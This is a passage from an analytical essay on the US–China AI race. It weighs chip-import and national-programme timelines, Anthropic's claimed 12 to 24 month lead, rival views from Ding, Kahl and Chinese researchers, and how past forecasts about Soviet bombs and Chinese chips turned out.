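The 56 percent estimate is based on the assumptions that every time between the low and high figures is equally likely and that a delay at one stage doesn't affect the others. Under these assumptions, the stages after the decision take 13.5 months on average, leaving 10.5 months of a 24-month window to notice the problem and decide. Those steps take between 1 and 18 months, so they are quick enough in (10.5 − 1) ÷ 17, or 56 percent, of cases. In practice, a government that is slow to decide may also be slow to issue licences, which would make very short and very long totals more common.

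The conclusion changes if analysts count from the decision instead. The remaining stages of the import policy take 6 to 21 months, so they always fit within 24 months. An official who announces a policy and promises results within two years may therefore be right, even if the country first noticed the problem three years before those results arrive.

The import calculation also assumes that the follower's government wants the chips. Beijing held back most of the H200s, so their delivery has already taken longer than the table allows. The national programme would probably miss even the ten-year window if it had to wait for Chinese EUV machines, which forecasters don't expect in commercial use before the second half of the 2030s.

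Both totals count the time until the follower has its first better model, which may still trail the leader's. In Gan's equation, a follower that doubles its research chips cuts a six-month lag by less than three weeks. Permission to import chips could therefore give the follower a better model in time and still leave it behind. A national programme takes much longer, but it leaves the follower with factories that the leader can't later take away.

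People who disagree about policy often assume different windows. American cyber forces might have a new hacking capability to themselves for about six months. Anthropic's window is roughly two years, since in May 2026 the company expected AI capable of transforming the economy and the balance of power by 2028. Ding considers ten years more realistic. Most of what a chip programme started today would achieve matters over Ding's ten years, but someone using Anthropic's window can reasonably ignore it.

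### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies act now against chip smuggling, rented chips and distillation, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic believes better algorithms wouldn't make up the difference, because researchers need computing power to discover them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap is access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

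Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. Gan's equation allows a rough check, assuming that the lag starts at six months and diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress. If American policy halved both China's own research and its diffusion, the lag would reach about 11.5 months after 20 months and eventually settle at 13.5. By Gan's square-root rule, halving China's own research would require removing three quarters of its research chips. The lag would reach 24 months within two years only if all diffusion stopped immediately, including papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. The lower end of the range is possible but hard to reach, and the upper end looks out of reach by 2028.

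The estimate also seems to leave out retaliation. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that China could restrict rare earth exports, and that the American AI boom relies on Chinese data-centre components. A policy meant to slow China could therefore slow the United States too.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from these measures, and other companies have similar interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that America must win the "AI War". These interests are a good reason to want independent support for the numbers, though they don't make the argument wrong.

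Ding mainly criticizes the deadline. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, the company's date was 2028, so the time remaining had hardly shrunk. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade to affect national power, the benefits of export controls shrink, and the risk that they push China to build its own chip industry matters more.

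Anthropic and Ding also disagree about how fast armed forces can use a new model. Anthropic says it takes weeks rather than years, while Ding points out that electricity took decades to change armies. The Pentagon's record of getting access to new models, which ranges from eight weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14 months for GPT-4, fits neither view very well. But Ding is talking about changes in how armies operate, which take much longer than getting access.

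### Does computing power decide?

The AI Futures Project also thinks computing power will decide the contest. In its scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028, because the United States has about five times as much AI computing power but spreads it across many companies. The group considers enforcing chip controls the most important step for anyone who wants an American lead, though it would prefer an agreement between the two countries. It sells no AI models, but it is known for forecasting very rapid AI progress, and its case for acting now depends on that forecast.

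The group's reply to people who stress Chinese talent is less convincing. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in researchers, each as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times as fast, because experiments would still need computing power. It concludes that even a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter. But if the same relationship held for smaller numbers, four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. By Gan's square-root rule, five times the computing power would make it 2.2 times as fast, so the two advantages would nearly cancel out. The true effect of talent is probably somewhat smaller, because the 25-fold estimate assumes better researchers as well as more of them. The group's other objection, that China may not have such an advantage because the United States recruits from the whole world, is stronger.

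The AI Futures Project accepts that its conclusion depends on how much time China has. If AI doesn't begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s, the project expects China to be in a strong position, with more energy and, by then, perhaps its own advanced chips.

Brookings gives the rate of progress as much weight as the present gap and looks at decades rather than months. It gives priority to foreign engineers because about two thirds of Silicon Valley's technology workers come from abroad. The author, an engineering professor at an American university, reports receiving far fewer enquiries from foreign students but admits this evidence is anecdotal. Persuading engineers who already work in the United States to stay would help much sooner than recruiting new students.

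### One race or several

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford University, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several fields, not in a single race with one winner. These fields include advanced models, computing power, the spread of technology abroad, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. But for everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code, Kahl considers the difference between the two countries' best models marginal. Kahl thinks each country will most likely lead in some fields.

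In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and one to spread it through the economy. On this view, how much time a competitor has depends on the race. A chip programme that comes too late for the next frontier model could still be in time for factory robots.

Anthropic agrees with Kahl that the competition has no finish line, and it lists four separate fronts. But it considers the intelligence of the models the most important, because better models would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Kahl and Anthropic disagree on whether a lead in models carries over to everything else. If it does, the window for models matters most. So far, the two countries have led in different technologies, which supports Kahl's view. But the models that could speed up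 other research are recent, so past experience may not be a good guide.

### Chinese researchers and American officials

Chinese researchers are divided too. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups saw a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One called even that estimate highly optimistic. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and that Chinese laboratories used most of theirs to serve customers, which left little for new research. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be growing, because American companies keep some of their best models private.

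Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. Yao thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, citing the rapid rise of Chinese electric cars, but wanted better chips, wider business use of AI and more willingness to take risks in research. Yao and the pessimists may disagree less than it seems, because an event with a probability just under 20 percent is still possible. All of them work for companies that would benefit from more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

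Estimates in the United States varied even more. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* collected these in January 2026:

| Source | American lead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia | "nanoseconds" | September 2025 |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | 3 to 6 months | June 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 6 months | January 2026 |
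| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 6 to 18 months | January 2026 |
| President Trump | "by a lot" | January 2026 |

Only Trump and Sacks held public office. Huang, who was not offering a measurement, had an interest in making the lead seem small because Nvidia wanted permission to sell chips to China. Sheehan was estimating how long a Chinese company takes to match the best new American model. That wait can be longer than the current lag, especially if the new model is far ahead of the trend, so Hassabis and Sheehan may both be right.

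### How past forecasts turned out

American intelligence badly misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. CIA analysts repeated those dates three weeks after the test, apparently unaware that American aircraft had already collected its fallout.

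Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, made a more accurate forecast in 1944, writing that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked uranium. It did at first, but he underestimated how quickly it could find more.

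Forecasters made the opposite error in the missile gap, when they expected far more Soviet missiles than existed. Recorded Future compares today's fears about Chinese AI to that episode and notes that President Johnson admitted in 1967 that the United States had built things it didn't need.

Predictions about Chinese chips have been wrong in both directions. Many analysts doubted that China could make 7-nanometre chips in useful quantities without EUV machines, and the US government designed its October 2022 rules to keep Chinese factories at an older generation. But SMIC had already made a simple 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin, which the research firm TechInsights identified in July 2022. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the next month that there was no evidence China could make such chips at scale,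 but Huawei went on to sell millions of the phones.

Optimists then expected too much. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to make 5-nanometre chips for Huawei that year. TechInsights identified the first Huawei phone processor from SMIC's next process only at the end of 2025, and found that it still lagged behind other companies' 5-nanometre chips. China also fell far short of its target of producing 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025.

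Estimates of the AI lag were too long at first and then too short. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. Epoch AI's later measurements put it at 14 months at that time, and it soon fell. A year later, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, Recorded Future put the lag at three to six months and said it was shrinking. The British institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months. Recorded Future's estimate may have been lower because it relied on ratings from users' votes.

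Lennart Heim of RAND made a bolder forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicting that China would probably match American models in 2025. It did by one measure, Stanford's AI Index, which found that R1 briefly equalled the best American model in February 2025 and that the gap had "effectively closed" by 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. On Epoch AI's index, however, China was still months behind throughout 2025. Heim also warned that comparing the best models would hide America's much larger supply of chips, and that part of the forecast has held up well.

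The AI Futures Project estimated a lag of three to six months through 2028. This has been fairly accurate so far, though the present lag is slightly longer and the group has since raised its estimate.

These forecasts have erred in both directions. Estimates of the AI lag seem to have shifted with the latest surprise, with analysts seeing a long lead after GPT-4 and a short one after R1. That is a reason for caution about the nine months that Tom's Hardware projected in November, just after new American restrictions and the release of several strong American models.

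In the older cases, the first Soviet bomb and the first Chinese 7-nanometre chips came sooner than forecasters expected, but large numbers of Soviet missiles and more advanced Chinese chips took longer. A country can make a first example with stolen designs, scarce parts and little regard for cost, while mass production needs reliable suppliers and experienced workers. These are only a few famous cases, so the pattern may be a coincidence. If it holds for EUV, China could produce a first working chip sooner than sceptics expect but mass-produce such chips much later than its government plans.
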